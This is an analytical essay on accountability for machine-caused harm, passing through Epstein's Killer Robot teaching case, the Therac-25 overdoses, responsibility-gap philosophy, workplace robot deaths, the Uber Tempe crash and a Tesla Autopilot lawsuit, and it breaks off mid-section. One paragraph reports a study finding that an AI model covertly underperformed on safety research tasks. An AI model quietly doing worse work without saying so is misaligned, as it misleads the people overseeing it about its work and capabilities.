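# Richard G. Epstein's "Killer Robot" case and accountability for harm done by AI systems

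## The killer robot case and the people it blames

*The Case of the Killer Robot* is a fictional teaching case about an industrial robot that kills its operator and a programmer charged with manslaughter over the death. Richard G. Epstein, a computer scientist at West Chester University of Pennsylvania, wrote it for software engineering courses so that students would consider ethical questions alongside technical ones. It is about 70 pages long and partly a comedy.

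Epstein received his doctorate from Temple University in 1988, according to Metanexus' biographical note *Richard Epstein*. The case carries copyright dates of 1989 and 1994. He presented it to other teachers at a conference in San Antonio with *The Use of Computer Ethics Scenarios in Software Engineering Education* (1994), and gave an update in Nashville with *Latest developments in the killer robot computer ethics scenario* (1995). Wiley then published a longer version as a book. Epstein dates the book to 1997, but a bookseller's record for *The Case of the Killer Robot* (1996) lists it as August 1996. The Online Ethics Center, which carries the case, also gives 1996 in its author note, *Richard G. Epstein*.

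The original case consists of nine documents: seven newspaper articles, one journal article and one magazine interview. Epstein invented the characters and the companies. The blame shifts because readers learn about events in the order a newspaper might uncover them, which is roughly the reverse of the order in which they happened. The first article has only the prosecutor's evidence, which makes the programmer look like the sole cause. Other people then provide more evidence, including a leaker inside the company, a colleague whom the company fired and a professor who retested the software. Much of it points to earlier decisions by more senior people, but one article is about how difficult the programmer was to work with, and a late one exposes the conduct of two junior employees. Epstein said he wanted students to see software development "as a social process", and a story that simply shifted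 the blame from the worker to the boss would have served that aim less well.

### What happened to Bart Matthews

Bart Matthews, a father of three, operated a Robbie CX30 assembly-line robot at Cybernetics, Inc. He was the first person to use the model in a working factory. In May 1992 the robot's arm began to swing violently and struck and killed him. (One document dates the death to April, and the journal article describes a decapitation rather than the crushed skull reported in the newspaper.) Jane McMurdock, the city's prosecuting attorney, indicted Randy Samuels, who had programmed the arm's motion for the manufacturer, Silicon Techtronics, and had misread the project physicist's handwritten formulas.

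The newspaper next learns that the project was six months late by the June before the accident. Ray Johnson, who ran the robotics division, told the project manager, Sam Reynolds, to finish by the first of January or "heads would roll". The division had lost money in each of its six years, and another failure would have closed it. Johnson added twenty programmers within days, but they spent the next six months reading manuals because Reynolds had not wanted them and would not spend time training them. Samuels's colleagues describe a brilliant and helpful man who could not bear criticism. He had once stormed out of a review of the module that later failed, over a complaint about its speed that was unrelated to the fatal error.

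The trouble went back further, to a dispute over method at the start of the project. Reynolds came from payroll and inventory software. The company's president, Michael Waterson, had moved him to robotics, against Johnson's advice, to save the cost of hiring someone. Reynolds insisted on the waterfall model, in which a team finishes the requirements, design, coding and testing in turn, and users see the product only near the end. Jan Anderson, a programmer with experience of user interfaces, wanted a prototype, an early working version that robot operators could try out. Reynolds fired her two weeks after she wrote in a memo that the team could not treat the operator's interface (the screen, keys and messages used to control the robot) as an afterthought.

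A committee of programmers who support Samuels then presents the requirements document, which amounts to a contract between the two companies. Silicon Techtronics promised in it that the robot would "cause no bodily injury to the human operator" even when something went wrong. The company also promised training, which the operators swear they mostly never got. In the journal article that follows, a professor named Horace Gritty reports that he reconstructed the accident on a simulator and found that the console's design kept Matthews from stopping the arm in time.

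The faked tests come out last. Waterson had hired a software engineering professor, Wesley Silber, to review the company's quality control, and Silber found that the recorded test results did not match the shipped code. Cindy Yardley, a tester just out of university, admitted that she had made up the results on Johnson's orders. Johnson had justified shipping the robot with what he called his Ivory Snow theory, that robot software, like the soap of that name, need only be 99.44% pure. The company's security chief, who had been secretly reading the staff's email for Waterson, supplied the emails that exposed Yardley and turned out to be the newspaper's anonymous source.

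### The terms the argument needs

Robbie's control program is deterministic, which means that the same sensor readings and the same values in memory always produce the same arm movement. Samuels also wrote the rules for that movement by hand. An investigator can therefore compare his code with the specification, the written statement of what the program must do, and find where they differ. McMurdock's indictment depends entirely on being able to make this comparison.

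A machine-learning system's behaviour comes from numerical settings that a computer has fitted to data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers might train a robot arm on thousands of recorded movements without ever typing a formula for its motion. Many trained systems are also deterministic once training has finished, so repeatability is a poor way to distinguish them from hand-written programs. Blame depends on whether a person wrote the rule that failed.

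In law, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A court asks what a careful person in the same position would have done, and it can find a programmer, a manager or a whole company negligent. Under strict product liability, the maker must pay if a defect in the product caused the harm, however careful the maker was. Both usually lead to compensation. Manslaughter is a crime, and a conviction generally requires worse conduct than the ordinary carelessness that would support a claim for money.

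### Four verdicts

McMurdock blames the programmer. She argues that Samuels had the right formulas but "negligently misinterpreted" them, that a man died as a result, and that society must protect itself from programmers who make careless mistakes. She has a good case, since even Samuels's defenders accept that he misread the formulas, and the robot's arm would not have swung otherwise. But she doesn't explain how one man's mistake got as far as the factory floor. Her best evidence surfaces after the indictment, in an email where Samuels tells Yardley that he cannot work out what is wrong with his function. He therefore knew that the code was failing, but he was replying to the tester who had found the failure, and his lawyer says he expected the company to test the code thoroughly. In the same email, he admits that he copied five functions from a commercial package and asks Yardley to keep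 quiet about it, which is unlikely to help him with a jury.

Ruth Witherspoon, a programmer who speaks for Samuels's supporters, blames the company. Silicon Techtronics had contracted to deliver a safe robot, and had described in advance the kind of violent arm movement that killed Matthews and a procedure for stopping it. She argues that the company had undertaken to guard against just such an error as Samuels's, and that he is its scapegoat. She also suspects collusion because Waterson gave money to McMurdock's re-election campaign, though the newspaper confirms only the gifts. Her legal reasoning is weaker than her evidence. Silicon Techtronics made its promise to another company, so breaking it would give the buyer a claim against the seller but would not clear an employee of a crime. When Silber's report comes out, Witherspoon says that either the programmer or the management must be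 responsible. The law does not require a choice between them, and McMurdock, who is by then talking about further indictments, seems to see that. Strict product liability would suit Matthews's widow better than a contract claim, since she would not need to have been a party to the contract. No one in the nine documents brings it up, and the widow herself wants Samuels punished.

Gritty mainly blames the interface designer, whom he calls "the more guilty party" and would charge with at least negligence. He accepts that Samuels's code set the arm swinging, but argues that a decent console would have let Matthews shut the robot down and prevented the death. Silber partly agrees but refuses to put all the blame on the designer. He suspects that the company knew about the software problem and was counting on the operator to deal with it. Anderson's memo also complicates Gritty's argument, because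 it suggests that the neglect of the interface began with her manager's policy rather than a designer's mistake.

Epstein makes fun of Gritty, who cites his own books, one from Vanity Press and the other from Angst Press. He also makes fun of the experts as a group, nearly all of whom find the cause in their own subject. The psychologist finds a personality problem, the testing specialist finds bad testing, and the professor of ethics wonders whether Samuels and Yardley ever had any instruction in ethics.

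That professor, Harry Yoder, blames both the corporation and the individuals in it. He calls Silicon Techtronics a sick organisation. Management made it sick by threatening people's jobs and putting the wrong man in charge of the project, and employees made it sicker through their own bad choices, in what he describes as a feedback loop. Yardley lied about the tests. Samuels stole software and, Yoder believes, took on a job that needed more physics than he knew. This is the hardest of the four verdicts to argue with, partly because Yoder never says how much blame each party deserves.

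### Responsibility and guilt

In Epstein's *A Conversation with Dr. Harry Yoder*, the interviewer asks who is responsible for the death. Yoder distinguishes responsibility from guilt. He says people are responsible if their actions helped cause the death. He calls this a matter of causality, independent of ethical and legal judgments, and thinks it is mainly useful to engineers and managers who want to prevent the next accident. Guilt is a legal concept, and the courts decide it. Samuels, Johnson and Waterson are therefore all responsible, but whether any of them is guilty remains open.

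The distinction is useful, but a purely causal test includes too many people. The physicist who wrote the formulas on a yellow pad also helped to cause the death, and no one proposes to blame him for it. Yoder has to bring ethical judgment back in to rank the contributors, and he does so for most of the interview.

His own opening example does not fit the definition either. He recalls a rabbi who taught him that, under the Talmud, when someone sheds innocent blood in a town, its leaders must go to the edge of the town and perform an act of penance, in addition to whatever justice the killer receives. The leaders answer for the death because of their office, whether or not they did anything to cause it. This kind of responsibility is separate from both cause and guilt, and it may be closer to what people want from a company president after a fatal accident.

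Yoder is sceptical of the criminal charge. He understands manslaughter to mean a reckless and irresponsible act that causes a death, and he doubts that this describes what Samuels did. He thinks the prosecutor's best hope is to show that Samuels deliberately hid his ignorance of physics. Yoder wonders whether Samuels hated code reviews because they might expose that ignorance, but he has no proof, and he adds that management may have known and not cared. Johnson seems to fit Yoder's definition better than Samuels does, since Reynolds's lawyer says Johnson shipped the robot after learning that the motion software was faulty. Yoder condemns Johnson's conduct as unethical but does not say whether it was criminal.

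The nine documents end before Samuels's trial begins, so they contain no verdict. In the seventh, the trial is a month away. Epstein's book *The Case of the Killer Robot* adds more than 25 articles, and the publisher's description mentions a "trial manuscript" among its materials. Neither that description nor the chapter titles printed with it include a verdict.

All four verdicts place the blame on people or a company. The case suggests blaming the robot only as a joke, in a cast list that says Robbie "never had an unkind thought about anyone" before he turned killer. Heron and Belford (2015) took the question seriously in *Fuzzy ethics*, after a factory robot killed a Volkswagen worker. They returned to Epstein's case, which they call a classic, and asked how far it makes sense to "blame the robot".

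### Epstein's stories about AI

Epstein's later work on artificial intelligence took up a different problem. The book version of the case included a story about the future, and one of the book's reviewers asked for more. In *Stories and Plays about Ethical and Social Implications of AI*, Epstein (2000) describes the 37 stories he wrote in response. They are set around 2028, and most take the form of invented newspaper articles, interviews and television scripts. Like the original case, they are material for classroom discussion, and Epstein does not present them as forecasts.

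In the essay, he worries that intelligent systems might "steal" skills and capabilities from human beings. In "The Great Brain Robbery", a professor from the killer robot book argues that this has already happened in government, medicine and the arts. Epstein also presented the opposite case in "Innocence and Knowledge", an interview with a best-selling author who welcomes AI because it frees people from the burden of knowing things. In another story, an orchestra performs Tchaikovsky's Seventh Symphony, written by a program that imitates the composer, and its success makes people fear for human composers. The theme returns in a play, *The Sunshine Borgs*. According to a summary by the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsibility in innovation, the play features a bitter former playwright who has lost his living to programs that write plays and music.

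The story closest to the killer robot case is about the Berkeley Ethics Advisor, an expert system. Expert systems are programs that hold the knowledge of human specialists, and this one contains more knowledge of ethics than any human specialist has. Epstein asks whether such a system would only advise the people who consult it or make their ethical decisions for them.

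## Tracing the fault: a misread formula and a trained model

In *The Case of the Killer Robot*, McMurdock's "smoking gun" is a sheet of yellow legal paper on which the project physicist had written three similar formulas, one for each direction in which the robot's arm could move. A newspaper shows the formulas, and then Samuels's code, to Bill Park, a physics professor who also programs in C, the language Samuels used. Park sees at once that Samuels had misread the dots over the letters x, y and z as bars.

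In physics, a dot over a letter stands for how fast a quantity changes over time. If y is the arm's position in one direction, y-dot is its speed in that direction. A bar over a letter stands for an average. Epstein does not print the formulas, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the sensors record the arm at 100, 101 and 102 centimetres, a tenth of a second apart. The arm has moved 2 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, so y-dot is 10 centimetres per second. The average position, y-bar, is 101 centimetres.

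A program that used the average as a speed would treat this arm as moving ten times faster than it was. It would do worse with an arm at rest at 101 centimetres, giving it a speed of 101 instead of zero. If the arm moved back from 102 to 100, its velocity would change sign but the average would stay the same, so the program's figure would not show the arm's direction. C gives no warning of these errors because it stores both speeds and positions as numbers without units.

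Samuels looked for the fault and wrote to Yardley that he had checked the formula "over and over again" and that it seemed to be right. Presumably he was checking the code against his own reading of the yellow sheet, which it matched. A banner on his wall read "You give me the specification and I'll give you the computation", which a colleague took to mean that he had little patience for checking specifications. Epstein doesn't mention anyone asking the physicist, who could probably have settled the matter in a minute.

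### Rerunning the tests

Silber's team exposed the false test records by rerunning the tests. The company had given Silber the results of two sets of tests on Samuels's code. Black-box tests check a program's outputs for given inputs, without regard to how the code works. Testers design white-box tests around the code itself, so that every statement in it runs at least once. Sandra Henderson, Silber's doctoral student, thought both sets were well designed. When she ran them again on the code the company had delivered, many of the outputs differed from those on record. The team also worked out that the delivered code was written after the date of the tests.

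This proved that the records did not describe the delivered code, but not that anyone had lied. Silber allowed for an innocent mix-up, in which the staff tested a correct version and shipped a wrong one. Yardley's email ruled that out, because she wrote that she had used a simulation instead of the actual software. Silber's claim that honest testing would have saved Matthews is too strong, since Yardley's earlier test of the real code had already found the failure and the robot was shipped anyway.

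The investigation depends on three assumptions that Epstein did not need to state, and Samuels's code satisfies all of them. Park needed a specification to compare the code with, in this case the handwritten formulas. Henderson needed the code to give the same result when rerun. McMurdock needed the fault to come from a person who had written the wrong thing.

Even so, Silber calls it "a practical impossibility" to make sure that a large program behaves properly in every state it might be in. Even a small program can have too many inputs to test. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to get through them all. Testers therefore choose the cases most likely to expose a bug, and Henderson says that passing these tests does not prove a program correct.

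### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine with conventional, hand-written software, and its faults were much harder to trace than Samuels's error. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built only eleven of the machines, which treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) used lawsuits and government records to reconstruct six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the six patients died from the overdose or its complications, a fourth died of her cancer, and two survived with injuries.

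Two of the deaths followed treatments in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, so she moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the beam. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error it registered corrections only during the first part of that time. An operator who finished editing within the eight seconds could leave the machine with its turntable set for electrons but its beam still set for X-rays, which need a beam current about 100 times as strong. The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations indicated that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads. The screen showed an underdose and the words "Malfunction 54".

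AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not produce a Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly explained that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital put the machine back into service, and four days later the second patient received a fatal dose. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, and they repeated it until the message appeared. According to Leveson and Turner, they had to type quickly to produce the message, and Hager needed practice before he could do it at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it the next day until Hager told him that typing speed mattered.

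The sixth overdose, at Yakima in Washington state, had a different cause. During setup, the machine's program ran a checking routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. If the counter was at zero, the program skipped the check on the turntable's position. The counter was a single byte, which can hold no number above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the counter was at zero. The beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, and a patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

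If presses of the button fell at random among the passes, about one in 256 would have hit the zero. An engineer who pressed it 100 times looking for the fault would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of finding nothing. Software like this can still be deterministic, but the machine's state included a hidden counter and the exact timing of a keystroke, and an investigator would have to restore both to reproduce the fault reliably.

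When people can't reproduce a fault, they tend to settle for a plausible cause. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines and told hospitals that the changes had reduced the hazard by a factor of at least 100,000. Later that year, a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn. The hospital's physicist wrote afterwards that, because of AECL's figure, the staff had not believed it was an overdose. They suspected the patient's heating pad instead and X-rayed it. Leveson and Turner think that software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too.

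There was also little for anyone like Park to check the code against. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained of "an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications". Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues more generally that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements and hardly any from coding errors like the one in Epstein's robot. Accidents caused by flawed requirements are harder to trace, because the code may match its specification perfectly, and the comparison that convinces Park of Samuels's guilt would then find no error.

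The code was only part of the problem. The Therac-20, an earlier machine, contained the same editing error as the Tyler machine. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the Therac-20's fuses blew whenever a new class of students arrived and began making unusual edits. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that stopped the beam, so the error only blew fuses. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of these hardware interlocks on the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of this protection. Since the same error was lethal only on the Therac-25, it is hard to attribute the deaths to whoever wrote it.

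One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, building on code for an older model. He left AECL in 1986. Lawyers in one lawsuit tried to take his testimony, but the case was settled first, and none of the AECL employees they questioned could describe his education or experience. Families and patients sued, and the suits whose outcomes Leveson and Turner report were settled out of court. The FDA declared the machine defective, and in February 1987 it had AECL tell hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment until the company had made further changes, including hardware interlocks. Leveson and Turner report no criminal charges, and Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the accidents were never officially investigated. Samuels, by contrast, is charged with manslaughter on the evidence of three formulas.

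### When no one wrote the rule

Suppose that Silicon Techtronics had trained Robbie's arm on recorded movements. The company's promise that the robot would not injure its operator would still be a kind of specification, and an investigator could still show that the robot had violated it. But the investigator would have nothing like the yellow sheet to help trace the failure to a specific error, because usually no single trained setting represents the arm's speed in a form that a physics professor could read and correct.

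Rerunning the tests, as Henderson did, would work as well on a robot arm controlled by a trained model as it did on C code, if the settings stayed fixed and the program made no random choices. Language models usually add randomness on purpose. They calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word and then draw one at random, so the same question can get different answers. A mismatch with an old test record would then prove little by itself. Investigators could save the random numbers used in each test, or repeat the test many times and compare the pass rates. If the record showed 100 passes in 100 attempts and the rerun produced only 60, the record would look very suspicious.

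Small changes in the input cause trouble even without sampling, because a robot in a factory never receives the same sensor readings twice. Conventional programs can also react sharply to a tiny difference, but a programmer can usually find the threshold in the code. With a trained model, testers mostly have to find such thresholds by trial. One passed test is therefore weak evidence about the next, slightly different case. Small failure rates also add up quickly. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

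*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 18 current models with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the same five averaged 86%, with individual scores from about 80% to 92%. Yet in every family these models succeeded at least once in four attempts, so they had the ability but did not always use it. Most of the remaining errors were in visual perception, which is a concern for robots that rely on vision to move safely.

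These figures undermine the kind of evidence Johnson wanted for his robot, a test document showing a successful run. They don't give a failure rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions on which a failure would be surprising.

Some faults in a trained model still have a human author. An engineer who filled a column labelled "speed" with average positions while preparing the arm's training data would have repeated Samuels's mistake, and a colleague could find it in the same way. Other faults have no such origin. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some tasks without saying so. OpenAI measured the gap and saw it grow during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but did not find the exact cause. Everyone involved in that training presumably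 made choices that contributed, but no one had written an instruction to do poor work.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines of this kind can cause harm for which no one is responsible. He assumes that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires knowing enough about how it will behave and being able to act on that knowledge. With a conventional machine, he thinks, someone always meets this condition. The manufacturer describes how the machine behaves, and the operator accepts it on those terms. The manufacturer is to blame if the machine doesn't behave as described, and the operator is to blame for misusing it.

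Matthias then claims that learning machines break this arrangement. They change their behaviour through experience, by processes that no one can fully inspect, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. He concludes that no one has enough control over them to be responsible. He doesn't expect people to give up the machines, and he thinks the traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't close this gap in responsibility.

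The premise about learning fits some systems better than others. Matthias had in mind machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, but the settings of many current models stay fixed after training, so a developer can test the settings it will release. Such testing is of limited help because no one can test every input, a limit Silber also noted for ordinary programs.

I find the premise about control the weaker of the two.

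It would excuse AECL, whose engineers thought the overdoses were impossible. Few people would accept that excuse from a company that had left out hardware interlocks and relied on a safety analysis that ignored the software. Someone can be at fault for failing to guard against a kind of accident even if they did not foresee the particular one that happened. Leveson and Turner treat unexpected behaviour as normal in complex software and conclude that designers must plan for it.

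Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp apply similar reasoning in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They argue that some harms are blameless, and that where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. On this view, the people releasing a system know in advance that it is unpredictable. A company that puts an unpredictable robot arm next to a worker has made a choice, and others can ask what tests it ran, how it limited the arm's force and why it didn't use a fence. Published results like those of Kelly and colleagues make it harder for the company to claim it was surprised. The person at the controls may share the blame, as the safety driver did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, but that doesn't remove the company's responsibility for its earlier decision.

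Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology, and that Matthias treats it as more rigid than it is. This seems right about how people behave after an accident, when they demand explanations and apologies as well as culprits, but it is less clear that they will get them. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish finding someone culpable from getting an adequate account of what happened. Blaming the company that released a system addresses culpability but doesn't explain what happened, and the developer can't explain it either if it cannot find the cause of the fault.

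The strength of the reply also depends on the evidence about what the company knew. It works well against Johnson, who knew about a failed test and would have been no less at fault if the arm's software had been trained. It works less well against a company that tested thoroughly and fenced off the arm, if the arm still killed an operator by moving in a way no one had seen before. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can call that a blameless accident, and the law may make the company pay without finding it at fault. Someone who thinks a death caused by a machine's own behaviour always calls for blame will say this is the gap Matthias described.

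## The person at the controls: operators, robot deaths and car crashes

Silicon Techtronics' promise of a safe robot depended on the operator. If the arm became dangerous, he was to type a sequence of codes that would stop it "long before bodily injury can actually occur", according to the contract quoted in Epstein's *Silicon Techtronics Promised To Deliver a Safe Robot*. On the day of the accident, the robot's software detected the danger and put a warning on the screen, but the company relied on the operator, Bart Matthews, to stop the arm.

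In *The Killer Robot Interface*, Epstein has Gritty reconstruct the last two and a half minutes from police photographs, the system log and a simulator. At 10:22.30 the words "ROBOT DYNAMICS INTEGRITY ERROR - 45" appeared on the console. Unlike every other error message, this one came without a sound, and it was green, which everywhere else on the console meant that a process was running normally. Matthews did not notice it until 10:24.05, when the arm was already moving violently. He tried the emergency abort, which took six separate menu choices, but the NUM LOCK light was on, so his cursor keys were typing numbers and none of his choices registered. At 10:24.45 the robot turned from the acid bath where it had been working and swept towards him. Cornered, he opened one volume of a four-volume manual and got as far as the index entry for error messages. At 10:25.00 he gave up on the manual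 and tried the abort again, and the robot struck him.

Matthews had lost 95 of his 150 seconds before he knew anything was wrong. The remaining 55 would have been plenty of time to press a large red button. Gritty proposes a mouse and a picture of the robot that the operator can manipulate on the screen, but oddly he never suggests a button or a fence. He has asked a doctoral student to spend most of a decade researching the picture. He also mentions that the simulated robot once took 20 seconds to respond to an ordinary command. A similar delay in the abort would have used up more than a third of the time Matthews had left.

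Training might have helped. The contract required 40 hours of it, including full coverage of dangerous conditions and a test operators had to pass. Witherspoon says that several operators swore they received about eight hours in a single day, with almost nothing on dangerous conditions. Another operator swore that no one had told them the arm could swing violently. The staff considered the test a joke. Witherspoon chose this evidence to help Samuels, but the manual lying open at the index supports her account.

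Many automated systems have a person as the last safeguard, and whether that person has real control affects who is to blame for an accident. The operator has to at least learn of the danger in time, know what to do, and have a control that works in the seconds available. Matthews had none of these. His case also depends on the assumption that the robot's software could detect its own dangerous state, because someone had defined that state in advance. A machine-learning system can make a mistake without detecting it, and then even a well-designed console has no warning to display.

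### Robot deaths at work

Most of the people killed by real robots were not sitting at a console. Robert Williams, often described as the first person killed by a robot, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. In January 1979 he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts because the automated retrieval system was giving wrong stock readings, and one of its one-ton transfer vehicles hit him from behind. His family sued Litton Industries, whose subsidiary had built the system, arguing that the system lacked proper warnings and safety measures. A jury awarded them $10 million in 1983.

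They sued Litton rather than Ford because of workers' compensation. Nearly every American state requires employers to join this system, which pays an injured worker or a bereaved family fixed benefits without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. In return, they give up the right to sue the employer, with narrow exceptions such as deliberate injury. The benefits are usually much smaller than a jury's award, so families who want more have to sue someone else, and the obvious choice is the maker of the machine. For the same reason, Matthews's widow could probably sue Silicon Techtronics but not Cybernetics.

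Wanda Holbrook's death in 2015 led to a broader suit. Holbrook, a technician at a Michigan trailer-hitch factory, was doing routine maintenance when a robot tried to load a part into the unit she was working on and crushed her head. According to The Register's *Family of technician slain by factory robot sues everyone involved*, her family sued three companies as builders of the robots and two as installers and maintainers. They argued that the robot should never have entered her section of the line and that some safety system must have failed, though they could not say whose. Queen (2019), in *Robot Maker Escapes Liability In Fatal Auto Factory Accident*, reported that a federal judge dismissed one robot maker from the suit in August 2019 because none of its machines had been involved.

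The employer usually decides how much training workers get, whether the robot is fenced off and how fast the production line runs, yet the employer is often not part of the lawsuit. A verdict against a manufacturer therefore doesn't show that the manufacturer was most at fault.

*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a death in Washington State, also in 2015, where a worker's safety depended on his following a procedure. A driverless forklift at a water-bottling company stopped and sounded an alarm whenever its sensors detected an obstacle, then restarted by itself once the obstacle was gone. The manufacturer instructed workers to trigger the emergency stop before clearing anything away. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator, kneeling where the sensors could not detect him, pulled a piece of plastic off the forks without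 doing so. The forks came down and crushed him. The state's investigators recommended that employers adopt the manufacturer's rules, train their workers and check that they comply. These recommendations are sensible, but a forklift that restarted only when someone pressed a button would have protected him even if he forgot the emergency stop.

A person carrying the controls can be in danger too. Schoonover and colleagues also describe a man who wore a demolition robot's remote control on his waist. He bumped the remote against the machine while moving a cable, and the robot pinned him to a wall.

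In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States* (2023), Larry Layne counted 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017. Most involved fixed robots that struck a worker while moving under their own power, often during maintenance. This suggests that fences, and locks that cut the power during maintenance, would save more lives than a better console. Because official records have had no standard code for robot injuries, Layne searched death records for keywords and probably missed some cases. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen found 77 robot accidents, with 93 injuries, in the severe-injury reports that employers sent to the federal safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Both counts are small for a country with hundreds of thousands of industrial robots.

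### The Tempe crash

Companies testing automated cars on public roads cannot fence them off from people, so they put a person inside. On the night of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat of a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated-driving system. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. In Tempe, Arizona, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

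The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its findings in 2019. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was some 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later settled on "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

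With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point so that the car would not brake hard in response to the system's false alarms. The alert to Vasquez sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about four metres from Herzberg, which was too late for any driver to react. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

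Engineers usually use trained models to recognise objects from sensor data, and perhaps no one can say exactly why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. But people had decided that the system would discard her track, delay braking and make no allowance for jaywalkers, and the NTSB could find those decisions much as Park found Samuels's error.

Vasquez was streaming a television talent show on her phone. The NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew of its test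 cars from two people to one a few months earlier. Its cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the operator. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Unlike the prosecutor in Epstein's story, who charges the programmer over an operator's death, prosecutors in the Tempe case charged no one who had designed the system.

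### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for an operator in Vasquez's position is "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can play a similar role in an automated system, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent and so protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447.

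Matthews avoided blame only because he was the one killed. If he had stepped away in time and the arm had killed a colleague, the log would have shown that he ignored an error message for a minute and a half and then pressed the wrong keys. Silicon Techtronics could have pointed to a contract that made stopping the robot his job, and to his certificate for passing the test.

Some operators are careless, though. Vasquez could watch the road, steer and brake, and Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Uber paid her to watch the road, so she needed no warning from the car. Elish's term fits her less well than it would have fitted Matthews, who could not have stopped the arm.

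It still partly fits her. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare events get noticeably worse at it within half an hour. Norman Mackworth showed this in experiments where people watched a moving pointer for occasional double jumps. A company that puts one person alone in a car that mostly drives itself can expect some of its operators to stop watching. An operator who does so can be careless, and the company can also be at fault for depending on their care. A civil jury can reflect this by dividing the fault by percentages, which a criminal court can't easily do because it has to find each defendant guilty or not guilty.

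### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, and McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator until he reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

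Much of the evidence against McGee came from his own admissions, which Judge Beth Bloom set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). He had not been looking, though he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that he, not the car, was responsible for reacting to stop signs, but he had also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but did not warn him or brake.

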